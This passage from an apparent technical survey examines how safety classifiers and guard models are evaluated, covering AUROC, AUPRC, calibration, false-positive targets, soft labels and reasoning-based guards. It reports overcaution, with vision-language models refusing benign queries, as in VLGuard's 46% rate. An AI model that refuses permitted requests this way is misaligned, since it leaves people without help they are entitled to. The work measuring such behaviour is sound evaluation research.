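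On HoliSafe, the average score was useful for ranking harmful items above safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.700, but unusable as a probability. Taken as a probability, it was worse on average than a constant prediction that gives every item the same probability. Platt scaling fitted on UnsafeBench kept the ranking unchanged and made the scores better than that constant prediction for five of the seven models.

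ECE also depends on the base rate. Weng and colleagues reweighted the test sets so that 5% of the items were harmful, and compared the average score with the score from the prompt that had the lowest training NLL. The average had a clearly lower NLL in 12 of the 14 combinations, down from 13 before reweighting. The single prompt had a clearly lower ECE in four combinations, up from two.

### The missed false-positive target

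Thresholds set for a 5% FPR on UnsafeBench's training images gave average FPRs of 16% to 20% on HoliSafe, with or without calibration. On UnsafeBench's own test images, the average score had an FPR of 6.0%, so this way of setting the threshold worked fairly well when the images came from the same source.

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. With the uncalibrated average score, the FPR on HoliSafe was 2.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 27.0% for Qwen3-VL-30B. The operator of the larger model would refuse more than five times as many benign requests as planned. The smaller model stayed under the limit but caught only 26% of the harmful items.

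Calibrating the average could not have helped, because it left the order of the scores unchanged. Weng and colleagues compared 127,428 decisions at matching thresholds before and after calibration, and none changed.

Isotonic regression changed the operating point for Llama 3.2. It merged so many scores that the best threshold within the 5% false-alarm limit flagged only 2.5% of the benign training images. On HoliSafe, the same threshold stayed within that limit, flagging 0.6% of benign items, but it caught only 5.4% of harmful ones.

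### VSCBench and needless refusals

VSCBench tests how well models that answer users avoid both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Geng and colleagues built its 3,600 image-text pairs so that similar items differ in safety.

In half of the pairs, the question stays the same and only the picture changes. For example, "How to extract active ingredients from this?" is safe with a picture of roses and unsafe with one of poppies. The other half come from the 450 questions of XSTest, the text benchmark on which Liu and colleagues fitted their temperatures. Geng and colleagues moved the key part of each question into an image in four ways, for instance by asking "How can I kill the content in the image?" with a picture of a Python process.

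The study tested eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier. On the pairs that differ in the picture, GPT-4o refused or warned on 66% of harmful queries and 11% of benign ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on about 90% and 33%, and the open-weight LLaVA-13B on 31% and 5%. Extra safety training did not reliably help. VLGuard-7B, a version of LLaVA trained on safety data, refused or warned on 62% of harmful queries and 46% of benign ones, worse than GPT-4o on both.

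Averages over categories also hid large gaps. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 72% of the harmful queries about discrimination but only 6.3% of those about pornography. Good performance on text didn't carry over to images. DeepSeek-VL caught 78% of the harmful XSTest questions as plain text but only 31% when they appeared in images.

These rates depend on grading by GPT-4o, which also helped write the queries and produced some of the answers it graded. The grading instructions class irrelevant answers as unsafe, so the benchmark's formulas count an irrelevant answer as a miss on a harmful query and a success on a benign one. A model that fails to understand the pictures can therefore look too permissive.

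Geng and colleagues tried four remedies that need no retraining:

- asking the model to think step by step
- telling it to check for risks first while avoiding excessive caution
- showing it one or two worked examples
- adjusting its activations in one layer towards those that accompany safe answers.

The first two had mixed effects. One worked example raised Gemini's TPR on pornography from 6.3% to 71.2% and its FPR from 1.3% to 4.0%. Adjusting VLGuard-7B's activations cut its FPR on discrimination from 75.6% to 44.6% and raised its TPR from 80.2% to 81.7%.

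VLGuard's change is better evidence of improved discrimination than Gemini's. Moving a threshold can't lower the FPR and raise the TPR at once, so the adjustment must have changed which queries the model refuses, not just how many. Gemini's TPR and FPR both rose, as they would if the model had only become stricter, although the TPR rose a lot for such a small increase in the FPR.

Both remedies made the models less useful. Giving Gemini one worked example lowered its accuracy from 85.3% to 80.4% on POPE, which asks whether an object appears in a picture, and from 82.5% to 78.2% on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Adjusting VLGuard's activations lowered its accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on POPE and 1.7 on ScienceQA. Step-by-step reasoning mostly preserved accuracy, but with it Gemini caught only 5.4% of the harmful pornography queries.

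### Why refusals do not give an AUROC

A model that either answers or refuses has one operating point on the test, and many ROC curves can pass through it. GPT-4o's point has an FPR of 0.11 and a TPR of 0.66. The lowest possible curve stays at a TPR of zero until it reaches that FPR, then stays at 0.66, for an area of 0.59. The highest starts at 0.66 and jumps to 1 at the same FPR, for an area of 0.96. GPT-4o's refusals alone don't determine where its AUC falls between those values.

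The earlier formula for classifiers that return only a verdict gives both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an AUC of 0.78, although GPT-4o misses about a third of the harmful queries and Claude about a tenth. On a test set that is half harmful, this AUC equals accuracy.

Refusals also don't show what a model reacted to. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a model may refuse because of a keyword without detecting the hazard in the picture. The benchmark changes the dangerous detail in the text or image and checks whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

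A real AUROC would require a graded score for every query. Since answers can vary between runs with the same settings, one could run each query many times and use the share of refusals as its score. With 20 runs per query, the score would have 21 possible values, and the AUROC would measure how often a random harmful query draws more refusals than a random benign one.

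## Using AUC to compare ways of training a classifier

A classifier's supervision is the signal it is trained to match. It depends on the type of label (a verdict of harmful or benign, a category of harm, or the share of annotators who called an item harmful), who or what assigns the labels (crowdworkers, specialists or another language model), and which output the training loss applies to. For most guard models that output is the verdict token, but it can also be a probe's score, reasoning that the model writes before its verdict, or the text being judged.

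Classifiers trained with different kinds of supervision tend to produce scores on different scales, so researchers often compare them by AUROC or AUPRC, which don't depend on the scale. A difference in AUC is evidence about the supervision only if the classifiers are otherwise alike, which they rarely are in published comparisons.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both classifiers should start from the same base model, because a classifier built on a stronger language model will usually rank prompts better, whatever labels it was trained on. They should also train on the same items, unless the comparison is about the choice of items. The developer should use the same criterion to choose the final checkpoint (the saved version of the model) for both. Keeping the checkpoint with the best F1 for one method and the best NLL for the other would create a difference in calibration unrelated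 to the labels.

The share of harmful items in the training data has to match too, although a mismatch may not affect AUC. Suppose one classifier learns good probabilities from data that is half harmful and another from data that is 5% harmful. On the same prompt, the first will give odds of harm 19 times as high as the second. Ideally both rank the prompts identically, so their AUROCs are equal, but their ECE, and their F1 and FPR at a threshold of 0.5, can differ widely.

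A fair comparison must test both classifiers on the same items and labels, which neither saw in training. It must also extract scores in the same way, with the same number of passes over each item. Weng and colleagues cut NLL by averaging over 15 prompts without any training, so a method that averages several passes has an advantage that its rivals could also have had. The same is true of a method that uses temperature scaling. A paired test on the shared items and several training runs of each method then show whether a gap is larger than chance would produce.

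### OpenAI's moderation classifier and Llama Guard

AUPRC comparisons came into this field with moderation systems from OpenAI and Meta. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They attribute its quality to several steps, including category definitions, labelling instructions, data quality checks and active learning.

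In active learning, the current classifier helps choose which unlabelled items people label next. This matters when harm is rare. If one item in a thousand is harmful, labelling 10,000 random items will turn up only about ten harmful ones. To test whether active learning helps, one could train one classifier on randomly chosen items and another on the same number of items chosen by active learning, then compare them on a separate random sample of traffic. If active learning also chose the test items, a larger share of them would be harmful, which would raise the chance level of AUPRC.

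Markov and colleagues report that the approach can produce classifiers that outperform off-the-shelf models. They compared whole systems, which differ in base model, data and definition of harm, so the comparison can't show how much any one step contributed.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses AUPRC to evaluate a version of Llama2-7b that the team tuned on a small dataset labelled under their own policy. Without further training, the model had a higher AUPRC than every baseline on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its AUPRC was comparable to that of OpenAI's own moderation service, even though OpenAI had trained the service on data with the same characteristics. When the team put a few labelled examples in the model's prompt, which changes no weights, it had a higher AUPRC than the service.

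In the remaining comparison, they trained Llama Guard further on a new dataset with its own policy. This worked better, and needed less data, than training a model on that dataset alone. Of the three comparisons, this one gives the best evidence about the effect of supervision, because both models were trained on the new dataset and the main difference is Llama Guard's earlier safety training. The other two don't separate the effect of Meta's labels from the effects of other differences between Llama Guard and competing systems.

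Using AUPRC removed the effect of the systems' different default thresholds, but not the effect of their different policies. The in-context examples may therefore have improved the ranking by conveying what OpenAI's labellers counted as harmful.

### Training on one token or on the whole text

A guard that learns only from verdict tokens gets one target per example. Lek and colleagues argue that this encourages shortcuts, because any feature that separates the two labels in the training data is enough to predict them. Their example is a guard that predicts harm with near certainty whenever a prompt contains the words "credit card details", whatever the rest of the prompt says. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, learns from the text being judged instead.

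It uses a masked diffusion language model, which predicts hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The team puts the label "unsafe" next to the text, hides some of the text's tokens, and records the probability that the model gives to the correct ones. It then does the same with the label "safe". The score is the difference in log-likelihood,

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

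A positive score s means the text is easier to reconstruct under the label "unsafe". To judge a response, the model is given the whole prompt and reconstructs only the response. If harmful and benign items are equally common, the probability of harm is the sigmoid of s, by Bayes' rule. At any other base rate, the odds need the correction described earlier.

Small differences per token add up over a text. If each token of a 40-token prompt is 5% more likely under "unsafe", s is 1.95 and the probability of harm is 0.88. For a 200-token prompt with the same difference per token, the probability is 0.9999. A score built this way could easily be overconfident on long texts, and training has to correct for that.

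The training loss has two terms. The first is the NLL of the sigmoid of s. This is essentially the loss that a verdict-token guard minimises, but here the score depends on the whole judged text. The second term rewards the model for reconstructing the text under its correct label. Without it, the model could give the text a very low probability under both labels as long as the difference between them was right.

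Lek and colleagues trained their classifier on 40,000 examples from two public safety datasets, half of them harmful and half benign. The table compares it with three existing guards. AUPRC and F1 are averages over six benchmarks. The ECE and NLL averages also include PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the last column is the FPR on that set.

| Guard | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | NLL | FPR on PHTest |
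|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.0875 | 0.326 | 12.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.1384 | 0.483 | 19.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.1091 | 0.479 | 23.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.0951 | 0.474 | 5.2% |

Qwen3Guard is the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its ECE is more than 1.5 times LLaDA-Guard's, and it makes more of the highly confident errors mentioned earlier.

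On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard has the higher AUPRC (0.898 against 0.845), but LLaDA-Guard has the higher F1 (0.776 against 0.689). Qwen3Guard ranks examples well, but a threshold of 0.5 suits it badly. This may be partly because the team ran it in strict mode, which counts its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe.

The comparison with WildGuard is closer than it looks from the averages. WildGuard has the lower ECE on XSTest and on BeaverTails, which is made up of responses. Leaving out PHTest, where every flag is a false alarm, narrows the gap in average ECE from 0.022 to 0.011. The F1 difference of 0.001 is too small to interpret without a confidence interval.

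### What explains LLaDA-Guard's calibration

These results don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because each guard has its own base model and training data. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the training set of Qwen3Guard's text-generating version at more than 1.19 million samples, about 30 times as many as LLaDA-Guard's.

The scores also take different amounts of computation. A verdict-token guard typically processes each item once, while LLaDA-Guard makes six passes, averaging over three random choices of hidden tokens for each of the two labels. More repetitions consistently lowered LLaDA-Guard's ECE on validation data, so some of its advantage in calibration may come from averaging, as it did for the vision-language models that Weng and colleagues tested.

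Lek and colleagues include a comparison that keeps the base model fixed. They took the trained LLaDA-Guard and, instead of comparing the two reconstructions, asked it to fill in the verdict token. Over five benchmarks, reconstruction had an AUPRC of 0.916 and the verdict token 0.889. The F1 scores were 0.833 and 0.792. (The printed average for reconstruction is 0.860, but the scores on the separate benchmarks and the printed difference both give 0.833.)

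The result shows that reconstruction is the better way to get a score from this model. It doesn't isolate the effect of the reconstruction objective, as the team says it does, because both scores come from the same weights, which had learned to reconstruct text and not to predict verdicts. Comparing the objectives would require training a second copy of the base model on the same 40,000 examples with a verdict-token loss. It would also require the ECE of the verdict-token version, which the team doesn't report.

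Another test checked whether guards judge the response or the prompt. The team paired 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The share of responses flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The reconstruction objective may help limit this rise, but it isn't necessary. The share rose by 0.4 points for NemoGuard and didn't rise for ShieldGemma, and both are ordinary verdict-token guards with separate templates for prompts and responses.

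Qwen3Guard's 42 points are striking because its AUPRC on XSTest's responses is 0.984, higher than LLaDA-Guard's 0.981. If harmful responses in a benchmark mostly follow harmful prompts, a guard can score well by classifying the prompt, so a high AUPRC on responses doesn't show that its classifications are based on the responses.

An operator could also recalibrate Qwen3Guard, an option the table leaves out. Temperature or Platt scaling would keep its higher AUPRC and might remove much of its calibration error, if the operator has labelled examples that resemble the traffic. Until someone compares the guards after the same recalibration, LLaDA-Guard's advantage is clearest for operators without such examples.

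### TWGuard and the word "reliability"

TWGuard is a version of Llama Guard 3 that Chu and colleagues trained further on prompts from Taiwan. They use AUPRC to compare its "reliability" with the original's. The comparison uses the same base model, test items and method of extracting a score for both.

| Measure | Llama Guard 3 | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.654 | 0.970 |
| TPR | 56.4% | 94.0% |
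| FPR | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| F1 | 0.676 | 0.965 |

The test set has 665 prompts, 20% of them harmful, so the chance level of AUPRC is 0.20. The rise in AUPRC from 0.654 to 0.970 is far too large to be noise. TWGuard ranks these prompts much better, and if "reliability" means only better ranking, the inference is sound.

A reader could also take the word to mean that TWGuard's scores can be trusted as probabilities, but AUPRC is no evidence for that, and Chu and colleagues report no ECE, NLL or Brier score. There is reason to expect a calibration error on their test set, because 20% of its prompts are harmful, compared with 7.2% of the training data. If TWGuard had learned perfectly calibrated probabilities for the training data, about 76% of the test prompts it scored at 0.5 would be harmful, an error that would not affect its AUPRC.

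Their comparison of training sets shows how the effect of a different share of harmful items can be mistaken for better training. They also trained on smaller sets in which half the items were harmful. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates and the numbers of test prompts, 133 harmful and 532 benign.

| Training set | Prompts | AUPRC | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
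| 7.2% harmful | 16,267 | 0.970 | 125 | 1 |
| Half harmful, with generated prompts | 2,336 | 0.950 | 128 | 5 |
| Half harmful, without them | 1,078 | 0.952 | 130 | 9 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that using a natural share of harmful prompts in training helps to control false alarms. But a lower share lowers every score, so at a fixed threshold the classifier makes fewer false alarms and also catches fewer harmful prompts. The table shows this pattern, which an operator could also produce by raising the threshold of a model trained on balanced data. The difference in AUPRC might reflect a real improvement in ranking, but the largest set also has seven times as many prompts as the next largest. The headline FPR of 0.2% comes from a single false alarm, and its 95% interval reaches about 1%.

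TWGuard's gain in AUPRC over Llama Guard 3 also has several possible causes. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 harmful prompts, and about 69% of them used a question form typical of Taiwanese internet slang. TWGuard may have learned what such questions imply. It also learned the annotators' policy, which leaves some sensitive prompts unflagged because the chatbot's training can deal with them.

TWGuard could gain AUPRC by recognising where a prompt came from, if the harmful and benign prompts differ in style as well as in harm. Of the harmful prompts, 621 came from an online forum, 48 came from chat logs, and 633 were generated by a language model and then checked by people. The benign prompts are ones that automated tools had scored as low in toxicity. On ToxicChat, TWGuard's F1 was 0.645, compared with 0.538 for Llama Guard 3. However, the Llama Guard 3 figure comes from Qwen3Guard's developers,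 so the two results may reflect different test procedures.

Chu and colleagues compute each score from the probability p of the first token the model produces. The score is p if that token is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe". This can rank two items in the wrong order when other tokens have substantial probability. Suppose the model gives one prompt 0.40 for "safe" and 0.35 for "unsafe", and another prompt 0.30 for "safe" and 0.45 for "unsafe", with the remaining 0.25 on other tokens in both cases. It answers "safe" to the first, which scores 0.60, and "unsafe" to the second, which scores only 0.45. A softmax over the two label tokens would give 0.47 and 0.60, the right order. A guard trained to start with a label normally leaves very little probability for other tokens, so the effect on these AUPRCs is probably small, but a fair comparison should check it for both models.

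### Majority votes and soft labels

Most training sets reduce several annotators' opinions to one label by majority vote, whereas soft labels preserve the disagreement. If two of three annotators call a comment hateful, the majority-vote label is 1, while a soft label might be 2/3.

With a soft label p and a score q, the usual loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. A classifier that fitted soft labels perfectly would therefore give the share of annotators who would call each item harmful, so its scores would be calibrated to that share and not necessarily to the majority verdict. Suppose two thirds of all potential annotators would call each comment in a group hateful. A panel of three would then reach a majority for "hateful" 74% of the time, and a very large panel nearly always would. A score of 0.67 would match the share of annotators but would be too low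 as the probability of a majority verdict.

This difference would not affect AUROC. If every item has the same number of annotators, a higher share of positive labels always means a higher chance of a positive majority, so a classifier trained perfectly on soft labels would rank items the same way as one trained perfectly on majority votes. Any difference in AUROC in practice comes from imperfect learning, for example because a classifier learns more from limited data with one kind of label.

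Earlier work found that soft labels improved calibration. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, classified the topics of Covid disinformation and the stance of tweets about vaccines. When they built soft labels from annotators' stated confidence, ECE on the topic task fell from 0.190 to 0.096 and F1 rose from 0.690 to 0.711. Label smoothing, which moves a small, fixed amount of probability from the chosen label to all the others, reached the same ECE without using any annotator disagreement, but its F1 was only 0.688. The annotators' extra information may therefore have mattered more for which labels the classifier chose than for its ECE. Wu and colleagues tested only on items whose labels were fairly certain, and they reported no AUC.

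In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, to classify hate speech, using about 42,000 posts with either majority votes or soft labels. The F1 scores barely differed, but on one of their two datasets, soft labels cut ECE from 0.106 to 0.037. The soft-label model also used a different loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions. When both models used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, soft labels cut ECE only to 0.055. On these figures, the labels account for roughly three quarters of the improvement and the loss for the rest.

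Khurana and colleagues found that a model trained on soft labels was better calibrated than one trained on majority votes, but its confidence was worse at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones. The error AUROC, which measures this separation, was 0.757 with soft labels and 0.781 with majority votes. An operator who wanted the automatic verdicts to be 95% accurate could let the majority-vote model decide 48% of the posts, but the soft-label model only 32%. Temperature scaling left the majority-vote model's error AUROC unchanged, as it must with two labels, and lowered its Brier score on average over the levels of coverage. Majority-vote training followed by temperature scaling is therefore the better choice for an operator who sends doubtful posts to reviewers.

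The way the team built the soft labels may have contributed. They applied a softmax to the vote counts, so a two-to-one vote gives a target of 0.73, and so does a single vote. An obvious slur labeled by one annotator therefore gets the same target as a comment that split three annotators, and the model's confidence may partly reflect how many people labeled similar posts. The team also chose checkpoints by F1 for the majority-vote model and by divergence for the soft-label model.

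*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison, but on general images rather than harmful content. It uses 10,000 pictures, each labeled by many people as one of ten classes. Each run trains the same small network from scratch on 8,000 of the pictures and tests it on the other 2,000. The NLL in the table measures how well the model predicts the full distribution of people's labels.

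| Training labels | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.728 |
| Soft labels | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.510 |
| One annotator's label, redrawn for each pass | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.505 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.626 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.553 |
| Redrawn labels, shuffled between images | 12.0% | 0.029 | 2.297 |

(The last row averages five training runs and the others ten.)

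Redrawing a label for each pass through the data works as well as soft labels because the two have the same expected loss. For a drawn label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the predicted distribution minus the label's one-hot vector. The average of that vector over draws is the soft label. With five to fifty annotations per image, redrawing had a lower NLL than soft labels at every setting, but no single difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

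Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, had the highest accuracy and the worst ECE. Shuffling the labels between images produced a model that was right 12% of the time, close to guessing, yet its ECE was less than half that of the majority-vote model. The only AUROCs in the study measure how well the model separates images like those it was trained on from images in another dataset, so the study doesn't show how soft labels affect the ranking of harmful and benign items.

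### Whether accuracy, AUC and calibration move together

The thirteen guards that Lek and colleagues evaluated allow a rough comparison of AUPRC, F1 and ECE. The rank correlation between average AUPRC and average F1 is 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. It is 0.63 between F1 and ECE, counting a low ECE as good, and only 0.32 between AUPRC and ECE, which is within the range that chance could produce with thirteen models. It makes sense that F1 agrees more with each of the other two metrics than they do with each other, because F1 at a threshold of 0.5 depends on the scores' values, as ECE does, while AUPRC depends only on their order.

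The pattern is different within a family of guards from one developer. The evaluation covers three sizes each of ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, two sizes of Granite Guardian, and two generations of Llama Guard. In all four families, the guard with the highest AUPRC also has the lowest ECE. This may be because labels and training methods differ less between one developer's model sizes than between developers, so a more capable base model improves both measures. Four families are weak evidence, but they suggest that AUC is a better guide to calibration when the base model changes than when the supervision does.

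## Why low false-positive rates can reverse an AUC comparison

AUROC covers every FPR from 0 to 100%, but many operators of safety classifiers use only a small part of that range. Shire and Kim set their threshold for an FPR of 1%, and Cunningham and colleagues refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The FPRs from 0 to 1% form a strip under the ROC curve 0.01 wide and at most 1 high, so they can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. The rest of the AUROC comes from thresholds that these operators would never use.

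### Two curves that cross

Suppose the ROC curve of classifier A connects the (FPR, TPR) points (0, 0), (0.01, 0.60) and (1, 1) with straight lines, and the curve of classifier B connects (0, 0), (0.01, 0.10), (0.20, 0.90) and (1, 1) in the same way. The area under A's curve is 0.003 + 0.792 = 0.795, and the area under B's is 0.0005 + 0.095 + 0.76 ≈ 0.856. B has the larger AUC, but A has the higher TPR up to an FPR of about 14%, where the curves cross. B has the higher TPR above that.

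An operator uses one of them to screen a million messages, of which 1% are harmful, at an FPR of 1%.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.795 | 0.856 |
| Harmful messages caught, of 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| False alarms, of 990,000 benign messages | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 38% | 9% |

The classifier with the lower AUROC catches six times as many harmful messages for the same number of false alarms. Catching 6,000 with B would require an FPR of 12.9%, or about 127,000 false alarms. Because the base rate is low, even a classifier that caught all 10,000 harmful messages at a 1% FPR would have a precision of only 50%, which is a reason to aim for an FPR well below 1%.

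B is still the better choice for some operators. Under Hu's cost formula, A is better than B as long as a miss is less than about 63 times as bad as a false alarm. Below about 1.7 times, flagging nothing is better than using either classifier. Above 63 times, the better choice is B at an FPR of 20%, where it catches 9,000 harmful messages and raises 198,000 false alarms. That could suit a first stage whose flags only trigger a second check. On a test set that is half harmful, B becomes the better choice once a miss is 0.63 times as bad as a false alarm, so a balanced benchmark makes B look right for nearly every operator.

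A has the higher AUPRC, but the size of its lead depends on the base rate. On a balanced test set, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.82. When only 1% of items are harmful, the scores fall to 0.24 and 0.05, because false alarms then outnumber true positives almost everywhere on B's curve.

ROC curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that developers tend to compare small variations on one classifier, and that when two curves are similar, one is unlikely to be higher throughout. He cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, in which only one dataset had a classifier whose curve was best everywhere.

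### Reasoning before the verdict

Guard models that reason before giving a verdict are a practical case. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Apple, compared classifiers with and without reasoning on two tasks, safety classification and hallucination detection. In hallucination detection, the model checks whether a supplied document supports an answer, and an unsupported answer is the positive class. In both modes the score was a softmax over the two labels, computed after any reasoning.

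For the safety task, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on examples that included reasoning. Across nine benchmarks, reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, but it cut the TPR from 40.0% to 13.8% at 1% FPR and from 19.8% to 3.7% at 0.1% FPR. Accuracy was the misleading measure here, since AUROC was also higher without reasoning (0.884 versus 0.855).

AUROC was less helpful for Qwen2.5-32B, which the team tested without fine-tuning. The table gives averages weighted by the size of each benchmark.

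| Task and mode | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 3% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 15% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, with reasoning | 0.882 | 24.1% | 44.9% | 57.8% | 78.1% |
| Safety, without | 0.879 | 36.1% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Hallucination, with reasoning | 0.906 | 32.6% | 55.8% | 65.4% | 79.5% |
| Hallucination, without | 0.889 | 51.0% | 60.0% | 64.1% | 76.9% |

On safety, the two modes have about the same AUROC, but at 1% FPR the model catches about 50% more harmful items without reasoning than with it. On hallucinations, the mode with the higher AUROC catches fewer at 1% FPR.

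Part of the reversal comes from averaging over benchmarks. The average safety AUROCs with and without reasoning are close only because of one set, WildGuard's responses, where reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.634 to 0.745. On the other eight sets, the AUROC with reasoning was the same or lower. On each of the six hallucination sets, the mode with the higher AUROC also had the higher TPR at 1% FPR. The hallucination averages for AUROC and TPR disagree because HaluEval, which has about two thirds of the weight, shows almost no difference in AUROC (0.921 with reasoning, 0.924 without) but a large one in TPR (34.6% with reasoning, 63.2% without).

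Other models do show a reversal within one dataset. On HaluEval, reasoning raised Qwen2.5-14B's AUROC from 0.893 to 0.904 but lowered its TPR at 1% FPR from 55.4% to 45.6%. At 3% FPR, the TPR was higher with reasoning, so the two ROC curves cross between 1% and 3% FPR. On WildGuard's responses, reasoning raised the AUROC of QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, from 0.642 to 0.667 but lowered its TPR at 1% FPR from 22.1% to 4.0%. Chegini and colleagues report 19 pairs of averages across all the models and both tasks. The TPR at 1% FPR was higher without reasoning in all 19, while the AUROC was higher with reasoning in nine.

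### How reasoning changes the top of the ranking

When a model writes out its reasoning first, its label mostly repeats the conclusion the reasoning has already reached. Chegini and colleagues tracked this by cutting off the reasoning after each token and measuring the label probabilities. In one example, the model's probability that a benign ToxicChat prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The average probability for wrongly flagged benign items also rose steadily and approached 1. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned classifier gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its wrong verdicts tended to be less confident.

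Reasoning lowers the TPR because it changes items' scores by different amounts, so that some benign items score above harmful ones and many others score almost the same as them. Extreme scores alone would not lower the TPR if the order stayed the same. Temperature scaling can't fix the problem because it doesn't change the order.

The fine-tuned classifier's scores do little to separate harmful from benign items among those it flags. At its default threshold, with reasoning, it catches 76.9% of harmful items and flags 15.3% of benign ones. To reach an FPR of 1%, an operator has to discard about 14 of every 15 false alarms while keeping the true positives. If all the flagged items had the same score, the ROC curve would be a straight line from the origin to the default operating point, and the TPR at 1% FPR would be about 5%. The measured TPR of 13.8% is only slightly better.

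On HarmBench, the TPR was 0.4% even at an FPR of 5%, where random scores would give a TPR of 5%. Either benign items had the highest scores, or so many items tied for the top score that no threshold could separate them.

Reasoning can help at strict thresholds when it produces few false alarms at the default threshold. On CovidQA, one of the hallucination sets, QwQ-32B with reasoning flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at its default. Its TPR at 1% FPR was 70.6%, compared with 26.6% without reasoning.

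One remedy is to average the scores from the modes with and without reasoning. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's TPR to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. On safety, the average gave Qwen2.5-32B its best accuracy, 82.2%, but its TPR at 1% FPR was 33.0%, below the 36.1% it reached without reasoning. An operator who cares only about the strict threshold would therefore do better to skip reasoning in that case, which also saves computation. A second remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. With reasoning on, this raised QwQ-32B's TPR on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, though the mode without reasoning generally still did better.

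Stated confidence did worse than token probabilities at a 1% FPR. When QwQ-32B gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, its average TPR on the safety benchmarks was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. Token probabilities from the same prompts gave 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. The two scores ranked items similarly overall, with average rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.81. But stated confidence had a TPR of zero at 1% FPR on several benchmarks, probably because too many benign items tied at the top values.

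### Fitting a probe to the AUROC itself

AUROC can also identify the better classifier but badly understate the difference. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted linear probes to 12 small language models from four families, using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts for each. The probe takes each feature's highest value across the prompt's tokens in one layer, then projects these values onto a single direction.

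The simplest way to choose the direction is to subtract the average activations of the benign prompts from those of the harmful ones. The other method starts from that direction and adjusts it to maximise a smooth version of the AUROC,

U(w) = (1 / (h × b)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(w · (xᵢ − yⱼ)),

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the activations of a harmful and a benign prompt, w is the direction, and σ is the sigmoid. This is the pair count from the definition of AUROC with one change. The function S jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the harmful prompt scores higher, so small changes in w usually leave it unchanged and give an optimiser nothing to follow. The sigmoid turns the jump into a slope.

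| Method, average over 12 models | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Smooth AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |

At the operating point, an improvement of only 0.007 in AUROC means catching about 910 more of every 10,000 harmful prompts, with no more false alarms. Both methods use the same activations and the same 200 prompts, so the difference comes from the fitting method. The comparison of LLaDA-Guard with other guards could not isolate that effect. Llorente-Saguer also chose each model's layer by how well the mean difference performed there, so the choice of layer should not favour the smooth AUROC.

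The smooth AUROC gives every pair equal weight, so optimising it raises the TPR at low FPRs only if the top of the ranking happens to improve. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, the mean difference gave the highest-scoring benign prompts scores that overlapped with those of many harmful ones. The optimised direction reduced this overlap, and the TPR rose from 65.4% to 83.4%. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 model, there was little overlap, and both methods had a TPR of 85.7%.

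In the same test, ShieldGemma 9B had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30.4% of the harmful prompts at 1% FPR. The probable cause is the benign prompts from XSTest, which sound harmful. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of the harmful prompts, depending on their source, when the benign prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest. XSTest supplied a third of the benign prompts in the full test, far more than enough to fill the top 1% of benign scores.

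### Hand's objection and the reply

Hand's main objection to AUROC concerns costs, and it applies even when the curves don't cross. Let c be the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, the ratio that Elkan's rule uses as a threshold. For each c, some threshold gives the lowest loss,

L(c) = 2 × min [c × (1 − π) × FPR + (1 − c) × π × (1 − TPR)],

where π is the base rate and the minimum is over all thresholds. A researcher who doesn't know c can average L(c) over the values that seem plausible. Hand proved that AUROC amounts to such an average, for a particular set of weights:

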